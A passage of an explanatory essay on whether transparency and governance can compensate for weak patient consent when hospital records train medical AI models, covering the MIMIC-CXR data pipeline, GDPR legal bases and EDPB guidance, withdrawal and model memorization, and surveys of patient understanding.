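# Consent, power and the use of patient data for AI: whether transparency and governance can make up for weak consent

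## How patient records reach AI developers and why lawful use is disputed

Hospitals and clinics keep their patients' scans, laboratory results, diagnoses and doctors' notes. Universities and companies want these records to train AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large numbers of examples. This is a secondary use of health data, meaning a use other than the care of the patient it came from. Medical research and health service planning are older secondary uses. A developer may need records from hundreds of thousands of people, and often nobody asks for their consent because the law does not require it. Critics and defenders of the practice have argued for more than a decade over whether this is acceptable, and whether openness and outside oversight can substitute for the consent that patients give elsewhere in medicine.

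### From a chest X-ray to a product

The path of a single record is easiest to follow in MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection of chest X-rays whose makers documented each step. It begins between 2011 and 2016 in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where the record is first created for the patient's own care. A doctor orders an X-ray, a radiologist dictates a report on it, and both go into the hospital's archives.

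Researchers at the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then wanted the archive for a data set. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hospital's institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, approved the project and waived individual consent. It did so because the work did not affect anyone's care and the team removed all protected health information, the details that tie a health record to a person. This was the likeliest point for someone to write to the patient or ask for consent, but the board did not require either.

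To remove identifiers, the team gave each patient a random eight-digit number and shifted each patient's dates into the years after 2100, which hid the real dates but kept the order of visits. Software looked for text burned into the images, such as names and birth dates, and covered it with black boxes. It also replaced identifying words in the reports with underscores. Two people checked each of 6,900 images and found no remaining identifiers. In a sample of 2,238 reports, the software had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying items, including doctors' surnames that are also ordinary English words, and the team deleted those by hand. At the same rate, the full set of 227,835 reports would still contain about 800 such items, most of them probably as harmless as a surname.

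The collection of 377,110 images from 65,379 patients then went onto PhysioNet, an online repository. Researchers get access once they take a course on research with human subjects, pass a credential check and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone. After the repository grants access, users decide what to do with their copies. With a data use register, a public list of who received which data and for what purpose, the patient could find out where the X-ray went.

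MIMIC-CXR has been widely reused. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) pooled it with collections from Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a hospital in Alicante and three in Vietnam, for a total of 650,982 images. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting with Lines and Tubes* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) names Google's MedGemma and Microsoft's MAIRA-2 among the models trained mainly on MIMIC-CXR. For the successor to MAIRA-2, Microsoft worked directly with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and used 2,427,411 studies from 744,860 of its patients.

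In the last step, the developer sells the product, choosing the price and the customers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a diagnostic product is safe and effective enough to market. A product's public documents could state whose records went into it, but they disclose little. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a review of 1,012 FDA device summaries that found a mean transparency score of 3.3 out of 17.

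Records can also reach developers more directly. Some Chinese hospitals sell anonymised patient data, and Caixin Global (2026) lists medical AI developers among those seeking it. Gradient Health, an American intermediary, passes de-identified images to developers and shares the revenue with the clinics that supply them. According to Imaging Technology News' *Gradient Health, DataFirst Team Up to Expand Access for AI* (2025), it is the imaging provider that opts in. Developers may also get data through tools used in consultations. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* reports a class action alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital let the maker of a transcription app take recordings of patients offsite to improve its products.

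Some hospitals tell patients about later uses of their data on the form they sign before a scan. *A Dataset of Abdominal CT with Artery and Vein Segmentations* reports that at University Hospital Ostrava in the Czech Republic, one form covers both the scan and later research on anonymised data. Such forms may not tell patients much. In an opinion piece summarised by Health Imaging, Mayo Clinic radiologist Amy Kotsenas and colleagues wrote that the usual American forms are too long and complex, seldom mention images, and fail to inform patients about secondary use.

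### The legal terms

The main law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom has kept in amended form. It makes the data controller, the person or body that decides why and how personal data are used, legally responsible for that use. A data processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. A hospital is the controller of its archive, and a company that only stores the archive for it is a processor. A developer that takes copies to train a model for its own ends is also a controller, because it decides what the data are used for.

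A controller needs a legal basis for using patient data, meaning a ground in data protection law that permits the use. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that consent is only one of several legal bases. The GDPR sets demanding conditions for consent, so hospitals often rely on another basis. Some systems use an opt-out, which makes the data available unless the patient objects. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies treat the choice between informed consent, an opt-out and presumed consent as a balance between benefit to society and the patient's autonomy.

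How much law applies depends on how easily someone could trace the data to a person. Three terms cover most cases:

- **Pseudonymised data** carry codes in place of names and numbers, and anyone with the right further information can still trace them. The GDPR applies in full.
- **Anonymous data** can no longer reasonably be linked to a person, and the GDPR does not apply.
- **De-identified data** lack a set of listed identifiers. The legal meaning differs by country, and such data are not always anonymous.

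MIMIC-CXR meets the de-identification standard of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. According to the surgical white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, HIPAA does not restrict the disclosure of de-identified data, while the GDPR governs any data that someone could reasonably re-identify. The same file may therefore be subject to privacy law in Berlin but not in Boston. De-identification also does not end the risk, since a trained model can leak its training data. *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes attacks that infer or reconstruct training data from the updates that hospitals exchange when they train a model jointly.

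A secure data environment protects patient records by letting approved researchers analyse them only inside a controlled computer system, without taking copies away. Users of MIMIC-CXR instead hold copies on their own machines and promise to follow conditions on their use.

### The objection

Some uses of patient data plainly break the rules. In November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that unnamed people had put radiology patients' information into AI tools without permission and against its policies (Stempniak, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The harder objection is to uses that break no rule.

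1. The law permits the use.
2. The patients do not understand the use and cannot refuse it without cost to themselves.
3. Other people decide what the records are for and take most of the gains.
4. A use of people's records is legitimate only if those people can understand and refuse it, or else have a share in the decisions and the gains.

Therefore a use can be lawful and still not be legitimate.

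The first premise is rarely in doubt. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that consent was waived for Stanford's collection, as it was for Boston's, and notes that the source publication for the NIH collection reports no consent procedure.

The evidence for the second is uneven. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 25 publications and two workshops with Dutch patients, clinicians and developers, and concludes that patients are often unaware of how their data may be used over time. But 14 of the 25 publications were commentaries, so the review is better evidence of what ethicists think than of what patients know, which surveys measure directly. Refusing could also affect a patient's care in Ostrava because, as the paper describes it,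 a patient who objects to the research would have to object to a form on which the scan depends, while in Boston nobody asked patients whether they agreed to the research.

The third premise fits some routes better than others. Karen Horton, then director of radiology at Johns Hopkins, was teaching computers to find pancreatic cancer on patients' scans. She told the public radio station WSHU (2018) that medical images legally belong to the health system: "You don't own the image." Her patients had at least signed a form allowing research. The Boston team gave its collection away, but a hospital that sells records clearly gains from them, and a developer that sells a product may gain more.

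The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which defenders of current law will attack first. Supporters of the premise say that a lawful use may still lack a social licence, meaning public acceptance of the practice as legitimate. The sociologist Everett Hughes used the term in the 1950s for the latitude that society allows certain professions, and mining companies later adopted it. Pam Carter and colleagues brought it into health data research in 2015 to explain why care.data, an English plan to pool family doctors' records, had run into trouble even though it complied with the law. They named reciprocity, non-exploitation and service to the public good as the conditions for a social licence.

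Social licence is a loosely defined concept. Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021), in *The social licence for data-intensive health research*, call its requirements vague and report that few of the nine publications they found using the concept specified who grants the licence. Popularity is also a poor test of legitimacy, because a majority may accept a use that wrongs a minority. Liu and Liu, who write about hospitals deploying AI rather than training it, therefore ask whether an institution can justify its authority to the people subject to it, including those who dissent. Sagkriotis (2025), in *Trust and Trade*, asks who profits, who governs and who benefits, and argues that unless these questions are answered, even lawful reuse of de-identified data may fail.

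### Three forms of power asymmetry

A power asymmetry between patients and the institutions that hold their data underlies the second and third premises. It takes three forms, and correcting one can leave the others unchanged.

The simplest imbalance is that hospitals and developers know what happens to patient records, while patients mostly do not. The remedy is to inform patients through plain notices at the clinic, a data use register and published results. Patients may read all of this and still be unable to change what happens to their records.

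Each side's bargaining power depends on what it can withhold. The patient needs treatment, and the hospital writes the consent form. The developer hardly needs any particular patient. Someone who withdrew from the Mayo Clinic's data, for example, would have been one of 744,860 people. A right to refuse without losing care protects that person but doesn't get anyone better terms. To get terms such as a share of revenue or limits on what the data can be used for, someone has to bargain for many patients at once. One proposal is a data trust, a body whose trustees manage data, or rights over data, for the people the data describe and owe them legal duties.

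Another dispute is over who decides which projects go ahead, for whom, and when they end. Muller and colleagues observe that medical and scientific professionals have mostly set the ethical boundaries of research themselves. The remedy here is to include patients in the decisions, and Sagkriotis asks for trained patient members with "real voting rights" on the boards that grant access. Liu and Liu similarly distinguish exit, the practical chance to avoid a system, from voice, influence over its purposes and conditions; a patient can have exit without voice.

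### The case for relying on the law

Defenders of current practice answer the fourth premise by arguing that legislatures have already weighed patients' interests against those of research and, unlike ethicists and hospital boards, answer to voters. On this view, demanding more than the law requires means asking to overrule a democratic decision. In Switzerland, for example, Article 34 of the Human Research Act allows research on existing health data without consent if consent is impossible or disproportionately difficult to obtain, no refusal is on file, and the interests of research outweigh the patient's interest in deciding. *A Central-Vein-Sign-Aware Deep-Learning Pipeline for Lesion Detection and Automated CVS Assessment* reports that an ethics committee applied the article to brain scans from Lucerne in 2025.

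More demands would also delay research, which harms patients too. The Boston team would have had to trace 65,379 people, some of whom had surely moved or died, and those who replied might have differed from those who did not, which would have skewed the data. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the need for such research by noting that Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015. The Mayo Clinic model suggests what such data can make possible. In a blinded comparison by nine radiologists, 4.6% of the model's draft reports contained a critical error, compared with 3.0% of the original reports. The model did worse than the radiologists, but well enough to write drafts for a radiologist to check.

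David Larson and colleagues at Stanford go further, arguing that clinical data become a public good once they have been used for the patient's care. Their framework, summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era*, would let developers use de-identified records without consent and might not let patients opt out. They reason that everyone involved has a duty to help future patients. Maris and colleagues set out a reply by the ethicist Müller (not the Muller of the social licence paper), who argues that the duty to rescue someone in immediate danger does not extend to data sharing. Müller adds that the risks are unequally distributed and more immediate than the benefits.

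How well the democratic answer works depends on the law in question. The Swiss article requires a committee to weigh each use. HIPAA requires no such weighing once identifiers are removed, and the Boston board's two grounds concerned care and privacy, not what the models would be for or who would benefit. Larson's group itself says hospitals should not sell clinical data for profit, especially under exclusive deals, a limit that HIPAA does not set on de-identified records. The argument from delay is mainly an argument against asking every patient for consent. A public register or a few patient seats on an access committee should slow research far less.

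### Five questions for any arrangement

Much of the dispute thus turns on how a particular arrangement works, and five questions bring that out.

1. **Can patients see the use?** People who do not know of a use can neither object to it nor knowingly support it.
2. **Can they refuse it with effect?** A refusal is worth little if it costs the patient care, or if it comes after a developer has copied the record and trained a model on it.
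3. **Do they, or people answerable to them, share in the decision?** Refusal takes one person's record out and leaves the purpose of the project to others.
4. **Can an independent body stop it?** An institution that profits from a use has a reason to overlook its faults.
5. **Do the gains return to them?** Patients supply the records and carry the privacy risk, so a use that enriches only others is hard to justify to them.

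## Consent under the GDPR when hospital records train a model

Suppose a public hospital in the EU wants to let a company train a diagnostic model on ten years of its records. The hospital made the records while treating about 300,000 people. The company will build the model for its own purposes and sell it, so the hospital and the company are both data controllers.

Training a model on hospital records must meet two requirements under the GDPR. Article 6 requires a legal basis, and Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, including health data, unless a listed exception applies. Explicit consent can satisfy both. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove that the person consented, and the person may withdraw consent at any time.

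*Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* set out the most detailed official interpretation of these conditions for research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, released them in April 2026 as a draft for consultation, so the details may still change.

### Testing the hospital's consent form

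The first condition is that patients agree freely. Recital 43, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. Public hospitals and their patients seem to fit this description clearly, but the EDPB takes a milder view. It tells controllers to avoid consent if they doubt that people can refuse, and gives the examples of prisoners, pupils, and unemployed or disenfranchised people. It does not think being a patient in itself rules out free consent, unless illness severely affects the person's capacity to give it.

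The hospital may not make care conditional on consent to the training. No patient's treatment requires the company's model, so the hospital has to ask for that consent separately. A combined form like Ostrava's would be hard to defend if a hospital relied on it as GDPR consent.

The hospital can probably meet this condition by giving patients a separate form and a real chance to say no. But the condition protects only their ability to refuse. Shabani and Yilmaz (2022) point out in *Lawfulness in secondary use of health data* that people usually cannot negotiate the terms and face a take-it-or-leave-it choice. A patient might gladly contribute to a model that public hospitals can buy cheaply but object to one that the company sells at any price it likes, and the form does not let them agree to one and refuse the other. Paying patients is not a simple remedy either, because the EDPB asks controllers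 to check whether money has swayed the decision. It sees little harm in covering lost wages and more in a payment that makes up a significant part of someone's income.

Specific consent is harder to obtain. The company may not yet know which diseases the model will detect, and it may want to reuse the records for the next model. Recital 33 relaxes this requirement for research by letting people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when nobody can fully identify the purpose in advance. With such broad consent, a person agrees once to a general area of future research. In 2022 Shabani and Yilmaz thought this practically impossible to reconcile with the definition of consent in Article 4(11). The EDPB now accepts broad consent on conditions. It considers "scientific research" alone too vague a purpose but medical research in oncology narrow enough, and it requires the controller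 to compensate for whatever the purpose leaves unspecified.

The EDPB illustrates this with a network of university hospitals. Patients agree to research in named medical disciplines, and the hospitals collect their data for five years before they must ask for consent again. An independent ethics committee approves each project. The network lists every project on a website and sends the details to patients who subscribe to a newsletter. These arrangements would let patients see how their data is used and let the committee stop a project, which consent alone does not achieve.

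The hospital in the example never asked for broad consent during its ten years of record-keeping. It also has to show that the company's work is research, because Recital 33 covers only research. The EDPB looks at six factors: a methodical approach, adherence to ethical standards, verifiable results that others can see, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. Work done for profit can qualify. An AI start-up that studies bias with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes its results qualifies, while a retailer that analyses its customers to plan its marketing does not. The diagnostic model could fall on either side. The company has a good case if it publishes its methods and test results, but if it keeps nearly everything secret, it will have to explain why its product development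 counts as research.

For consent to be informed, patients must know at least who the controller is and what the data are for. The hospital can put that on one page, but the page may not mean much to them. Shabani and Yilmaz argue that consent fails to involve people in any meaningful way because patients know less than controllers and research projects are complex. Kondrup (2025), in *AI in Medicine*, fears that consent is turning into "a checkbox, rather than a safeguard", because patients cannot easily grasp what an AI developer will do. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the comprehension studies in the next section test them.

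Explicit consent requires an express statement. Silence does not count as consent under the GDPR, so an opt-out does not qualify, however widely the hospital advertises it. To rely on explicit consent, the hospital would have to contact all 300,000 people and could use only the records of those who answered yes. *The need to develop health data transaction disclosure requirements* (2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, warns that default opt-outs for AI training may undermine informed consent.

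Relying on consent would skew the sample. In the thesis *A fair balance*, Kist (2024), a data protection officer at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, notes that consent rates differ between diseases, populations and minority groups. A diagnostic model trained on few patients from a group may perform worse for that group, which is a safety problem. Some patients cannot express a wish at all, and Kist devotes a chapter to people who develop dementia.

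Consent could therefore work for a small, well-explained study with patients whom the hospital still sees. Collecting it for ten years of records would be slow, and the hospital would not get it from everyone.

### Legal grounds other than consent

Most large-scale secondary use rests on other grounds. The GDPR does not rank consent above them. Kist quotes an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who doubted in 2022 that the regulation's objective is to give people control over their data "as a right in itself". The main combinations open to the hospital and the company are these:

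| Ground | Legal basis in Article 6 | Exception in Article 9 | Who could use it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | 6(1)(a) | 9(2)(a) | Either, for patients who agree |
| Research in the public interest | 6(1)(e), for a task laid down in law | 9(2)(j), under a law with safeguards | The hospital, and the company if the law covers it |
| Public health | 6(1)(e), for a task laid down in law | 9(2)(i), under a law with safeguards | Mainly public bodies, for instance to check the safety of medicines or devices |
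| Legitimate interest | 6(1)(f), after a balancing test | None of its own, so it must borrow one | The company |

Companies are most likely to misread the last row. Under the legitimate interest basis, a controller weighs its own interest against those of the people in the data. The EDPB gives research considerable weight in that balance, whether or not anyone profits from it. But passing this test satisfies only Article 6. The company still needs an exception for health data, and without consent that normally means a law that authorises the research and prescribes safeguards.

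Such laws differ from country to country, so the same company's plan could be approved in one member state and refused in another. The EDPB lists provisions intended to serve this purpose in Denmark, Germany, Finland and elsewhere. In the Netherlands, the national code of conduct for health research starts from explicit consent, and Kist concludes that Parliament would have to amend several articles to fit the European Health Data Space, the EU's new permit system. Shabani and Yilmaz report that these national differences have limited the practical effect of the research exemption.

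The hospital must also comply with purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they were collected. Article 5(1)(b) presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. The EDPB extends this presumption to the hospital's transfer of the records to the company, so neither has to assess whether training a model is compatible with treating patients. Lawyers had been less sure of this. In 2022, Shabani and Yilmaz thought that sensitive data might still require such an assessment. The presumption covers only purpose limitation, so both controllers still need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. It also doesn't cover later reuse for purposes other than research, so the company would have to pass the full compatibility test to use the records for marketing.

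### What the hospital must tell patients

Even when a hospital does not rely on consent, Article 13 requires it to inform patients before using their records for a new purpose, because it collected the data directly from them. The EDPB expects the hospital to look for current contact details where it reasonably can. If it cannot find them, it should inform patients through websites, posters in clinics, local newspapers and patient organisations. A hospital that plans research and knowingly deletes the contact details may breach the regulation.

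Because the company received the data second-hand, a different article, Article 14, governs its duties. Article 14(5)(b) exempts it from informing people individually if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. The EDPB's leading example is large registries with outdated addresses, and another is data more than ten years old. The hospital's records only just reach that age, and many of its patients still come in for appointments. The company could ask the hospital to write to the patients, a practice the EDPB recommends.

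Once informed, patients can object under Article 21, on grounds relating to their own situation. The controller may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. Erasure is sometimes the stronger right, because a controller may refuse to erase research data only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB observes that one person's data will seldom matter that much in a very large data set. Because each patient is easy to replace, patients have no bargaining power, but the company also has little excuse for keeping the record of someone who wants it erased.

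### Three kinds of consent

Hospitals ask for consent under several sets of rules at once, which causes much confusion. Research ethics, and some laws on clinical trials, require people to agree to take part in a study. According to the EDPB, this agreement protects dignity and bodily integrity, but it does not automatically meet the GDPR's conditions for consent. A hospital may ask for this agreement and still base the data processing on a research law. When the Boston review board waived consent for the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, it settled a question of American research ethics. A European hospital with the same waiver would still have needed a legal basis under the GDPR.

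Doctors also owe their patients a duty of confidentiality, which is separate from the GDPR and usually comes from national law. In the Netherlands, the civil code's rules on medical treatment include this duty and set their own conditions for sharing records with anyone not involved in the patient's care. In England, the courts developed the duty of confidence. The hospital could therefore comply with the GDPR and still breach confidentiality by giving the company identifiable records.

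Patients are unlikely to keep these layers apart. In *The imaginary of informed consent*, Sengupta and Mohandas describe a similar layering under India's 2023 data protection act. Patients there consent to a medical procedure, then to a digital health record, and implicitly to the training of future AI models, often without understanding the scope or the risks. Sengupta and Mohandas propose adding other forms of governance to individual consent. Their article, summarised in The Living Library, a digest of governance research, concerns Indian law and so applies to the GDPR only by analogy.

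### Withdrawal after training

If a patient did consent but withdraws her consent a year later, everything the company did with her record before then remains lawful, including the training. The company must stop using the record and, unless it has another legal basis for keeping it, delete or anonymise it.

A developer can easily delete a patient's record from the training set, but removing its influence from the model is hard. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, by tiny amounts in response to each example, and nobody can identify the parameters that came from one patient. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the record. A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data into parts and training a component on each, so that only one component needs retraining. Other techniques alter the finished model to behave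 like one trained without the record, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked. A company that releases a new version every year could leave out all the withdrawn records each time. Until then, the old version and any copies that customers hold stay as they are.

Whether the GDPR applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They judge each case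 from the developer's documentation of how it limited the data, made people harder to identify and tested the model's resistance to attack.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined language models after further training on medical literature, medical test questions and more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The models reproduced passages of their training text in all three settings, and more often than earlier work had found for general language models. Some passages were harmless, such as clinical guidelines and stock phrases, but others contained sensitive clinical details.

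In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on coded hospital records rather than written notes. They prompted it with parts of real patients' histories and checked what it filled in. The tests were designed to distinguish memorized records from medical knowledge, since a model that infers diabetes from an insulin prescription has revealed nothing about its training set. Leakage grew with the amount the attacker already knew about the patient. This makes the danger smaller in practice, because someone who holds most of a record has less need to attack a model for the rest.

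An attacker can learn far less from a diagnostic model that returns only a risk score than from one that writes text, although the score may still reveal whether a person's record was in the training set. The company in the example therefore has a fair chance of showing that its model is anonymous. If it succeeds, the patient's withdrawal of consent applies only to the training set, and the company can keep selling the model trained on her record.

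The same logic applies to records that a company used unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, regulators may find that the original breach affects whether its later use is lawful, and they expect any other firm that deploys it to check where the data came from. If the company has made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and that the earlier breach should not affect it, although regulators can still punish the breach. The EDPB's opinion left open some of the hardest questions for hospitals. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion excluded special category data, which include health data, and the compatibility of purposes.

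### Coded records after EDPS v SRB

The hospital in the example would send the company pseudonymised records and keep the key to the codes, so the records would remain personal data for the hospital. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered whether such data are also personal data for a recipient without the key, like the company here.

In this case, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the agency had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) analyses the judgment. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026)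 summarises it as meaning that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. Whether they are depends on who holds them and what that party could realistically find out.

The Court sided with data subjects on the duty to inform. *Anonymisation After SRB* stresses that this duty depends on the controller's position at the time of collection, regardless of what the recipient can see later. The hospital therefore cannot withhold the company's involvement from patients on the grounds that the company will be unable to identify them.

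In July 2026 the regulators incorporated the ruling into draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for consultation until 30 October. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data set can be personal for one party and anonymous for another under the draft. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) still describes the approach as cautious, and it would be difficult to show that ten years of dated visits, scans and rare diagnoses are anonymous. If the company succeeded, however, patients would lose their GDPR rights against it. They could object only to the hospital, which by then may have little control over the copies.

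### Reform in Brussels and London

The European Commission wants to go further and write a version of the *SRB* reasoning into the definition of personal data. It proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The regulators welcomed much of the package but objected to the new definition. The National Law Review reports "marked unease" about it in their joint opinion of February 2026. Members of the European Parliament then tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site.

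The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, added standards for pseudonymisation and sought to make AI training easier. The last point drew the fiercest criticism. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the outcome "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies. The Council still has to negotiate the text with Parliament, so for now the hospital must follow the current GDPR.

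The UK has already moved the idea in Recital 33 into the binding text of its version of the GDPR, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Consent to an area of scientific research is valid there even if nobody can fully identify the purposes at the time, provided that the request meets recognised ethical standards and, where possible, lets people agree to only part of the research. The Act defines scientific research as any research, commercial or not, that can reasonably be described as scientific, which is a looser test than the EDPB's six factors. Researchers also don't have to tell people about a new research use of data collected directly from them if doing so would take disproportionate effort. A British hospital could therefore rely on broad consent more safely than a French one, and could more easily justify using data without notifying each patient.

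### A duty to take part

In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research* (2018), Angela Ballantyne and Owen Schaefer add an ethical argument to the legal one for using records without consent. They argue that citizens have an ethical obligation to share health information for research, and that this obligation justifies using records without explicit consent more widely. Ethics committees usually allow research on identifiable records without consent only if asking for it would be impracticable. For some studies, Ballantyne and Schaefer think committees should instead ask whether the research serves the public good, whether the public has helped shape it and whether the institution is open about it.

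A hospital that quietly passed records to a company under an exclusive contract would fail the test of openness, however useful the product. The weak step in the argument is from a duty to share health data to permission to use it. People may have a duty to give to charity, but that does not entitle a charity to take their savings. Defenders can point out that societies enforce some duties to contribute, such as paying taxes, but taxes rest on a law that sets the amount and the purpose, and a general moral duty cannot replace such a law. The nearest equivalent for health data would be a research law under Article 9(2)(j) that specifies who may use the records, for what purpose and with which safeguards.

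Critics also question how far the duty extends, as Müller did in reply to Larson's group. In *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?*, Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues (2018) accept that such a duty may exist but want it justified for each study, based on the risks and the kind of data. They also distinguish a moral duty to take part from a legal one. Their caution fits the hospital's case, because its patients may owe something to future patients, who could benefit from earlier diagnosis, but owe nothing to the company's shareholders. Whether their contribution reaches those future patients depends on the price the company charges.

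## What patients know and understand about the use of their data

Critics of consent argue that patients cannot grasp what an AI developer will do with their records. Researchers can test that claim, but surveys often mix up awareness, understanding and approval. Patients may not know that anyone reuses their records. They may know, and sign a form about it, but misunderstand the form. Or they may understand the use well and either object to it or be glad to help. A poll in which nine out of ten people support data sharing measures only their approval, not how many of them knew their data was already being shared.

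### Awareness of reuse

In Quebec, researchers may use health records for observational studies without telling the people concerned. Cumyn, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research*, report a telephone survey of 366 adults in the province from late 2023. Among the 316 who answered the relevant questions, 54.4% did not think that researchers used their health data. Another 17.7% thought that researchers used the data, but not without their knowledge. Only 27.8% described the situation correctly. Some of the 54.4% may have been right about their own records, but few are likely to have had a way to check.

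The response rate was only 9.4%, and two-thirds of respondents had a college or university degree, compared with 45% of Quebec's population. Educated people who agree to a survey about research probably know more about it than other Quebecers, so the population overall may be less aware than the survey results suggest.

After the knowledge questions, the interviewers told all respondents that researchers may use health data without people's knowledge or consent. Even so, 83% expressed high or very high trust in university researchers. This suggests that the public's trust doesn't depend solely on ignorance of what researchers do, although respondents had little time during the phone call to think about what they were told.

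About 91% of respondents thought it important for Quebecers to have ways of finding out about research uses within five years, and 76% expected such information to increase their trust. People do not always predict their own reactions well, however. Respondents who already knew about the practice, or already trusted public researchers, were also the most likely to expect a website to raise their trust in health service researchers. A data use register could therefore mainly reassure people who already have this knowledge or trust, rather than those who need more reassurance.

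Patients might hear from their doctors about how their data is reused, but many doctors are unsure of the subject. *Key Stakeholders' Knowledge, Opinions, and Interests on Real‐World Evidence*, a very small EU-wide survey, found that 17 of 27 patients had never been taught about the research use of routine health data, and that 9 of 23 physicians did not feel very confident about explaining it.

Patients who wrongly believe that none of their sample is kept have no reason to ask who reuses it. *Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials* found that almost half of its participants in Uganda believed that laboratories destroyed their samples straight after testing.

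### Understanding a broad consent form

Richter, Borzikowsky and colleagues sent a web survey to 22,000 Dutch patients in 2019 (*Secondary research use of personal medical data*, 2020). Of the 7,430 who took part, 5,258 chose to read a brochure and a hypothetical broad consent form, and then answered questions about what they had read. In an earlier survey, 254 German patients were asked much the same questions. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

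| What readers had to recognise | Dutch patients | German patients |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific scope of the use | 54.1% | 46.1% |
| Possible use by external researchers | 59.0% | 31.9% |
| The right to withdraw | 76.8% | 64.6% |
| Data protection is not absolute | 84.5% | 55.9% |
| Consenting brings no immediate personal benefit | 91.6% | 66.9% |

For the first three items, readers saw two contradictory statements and had to affirm only the correct one. A reader picking one at random would have been right half the time, so the score of 54.1% on the scope of the research is weak evidence that readers understood it. Scores were lowest on scope and outside access, the topics that matter most when a hospital passes records to a developer.

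Yet 92.3% of the 3,708 readers who had stated their attitude to research earlier in the survey would have given broad consent, about the same share as in Germany. Many of them must have misjudged how widely their data could be shared. They may have been agreeing to medical research in general more than to the specific terms, since support for research was the reason they gave most often. A hospital can take that preference seriously, but it is not informed consent to a particular use.

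The Dutch patients also had an easier task than most. The majority were over 60 and highly educated, they read a simplified text at home, and those who didn't want to read it could skip it. A patient who gets the same form at a hospital admission desk is likely to take in less. None of these questions covered AI training, which would also require patients to understand that a model may outlast the data set it was trained on.

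Patients also have trouble understanding consent outside data use. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed studies of consent in clinical trials and medical practice and found that patients had a limited grasp of its basic components. With broad consent, part of the problem is the form itself. Some of the patient representatives in *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* found the form's general descriptions of future use unintelligible and doubted that agreeing to them could count as consent at all. Educating patients better would not solve this, because the form cannot describe projects that nobody has planned yet.

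### Shorter forms, chatbots and entrance exams

The trials give little reason to think that shorter consent forms improve understanding. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* compared the two lengths among people joining a genetic study. Of the 92 who received the short form, 51.1% rated their understanding of the study's purpose as good, compared with 52.6% of the 76 who received the standard form. About a quarter of the standard group said they had a poor understanding of how to withdraw. Participants rated their own understanding, so the trial cannot show whether either group's ratings were accurate.

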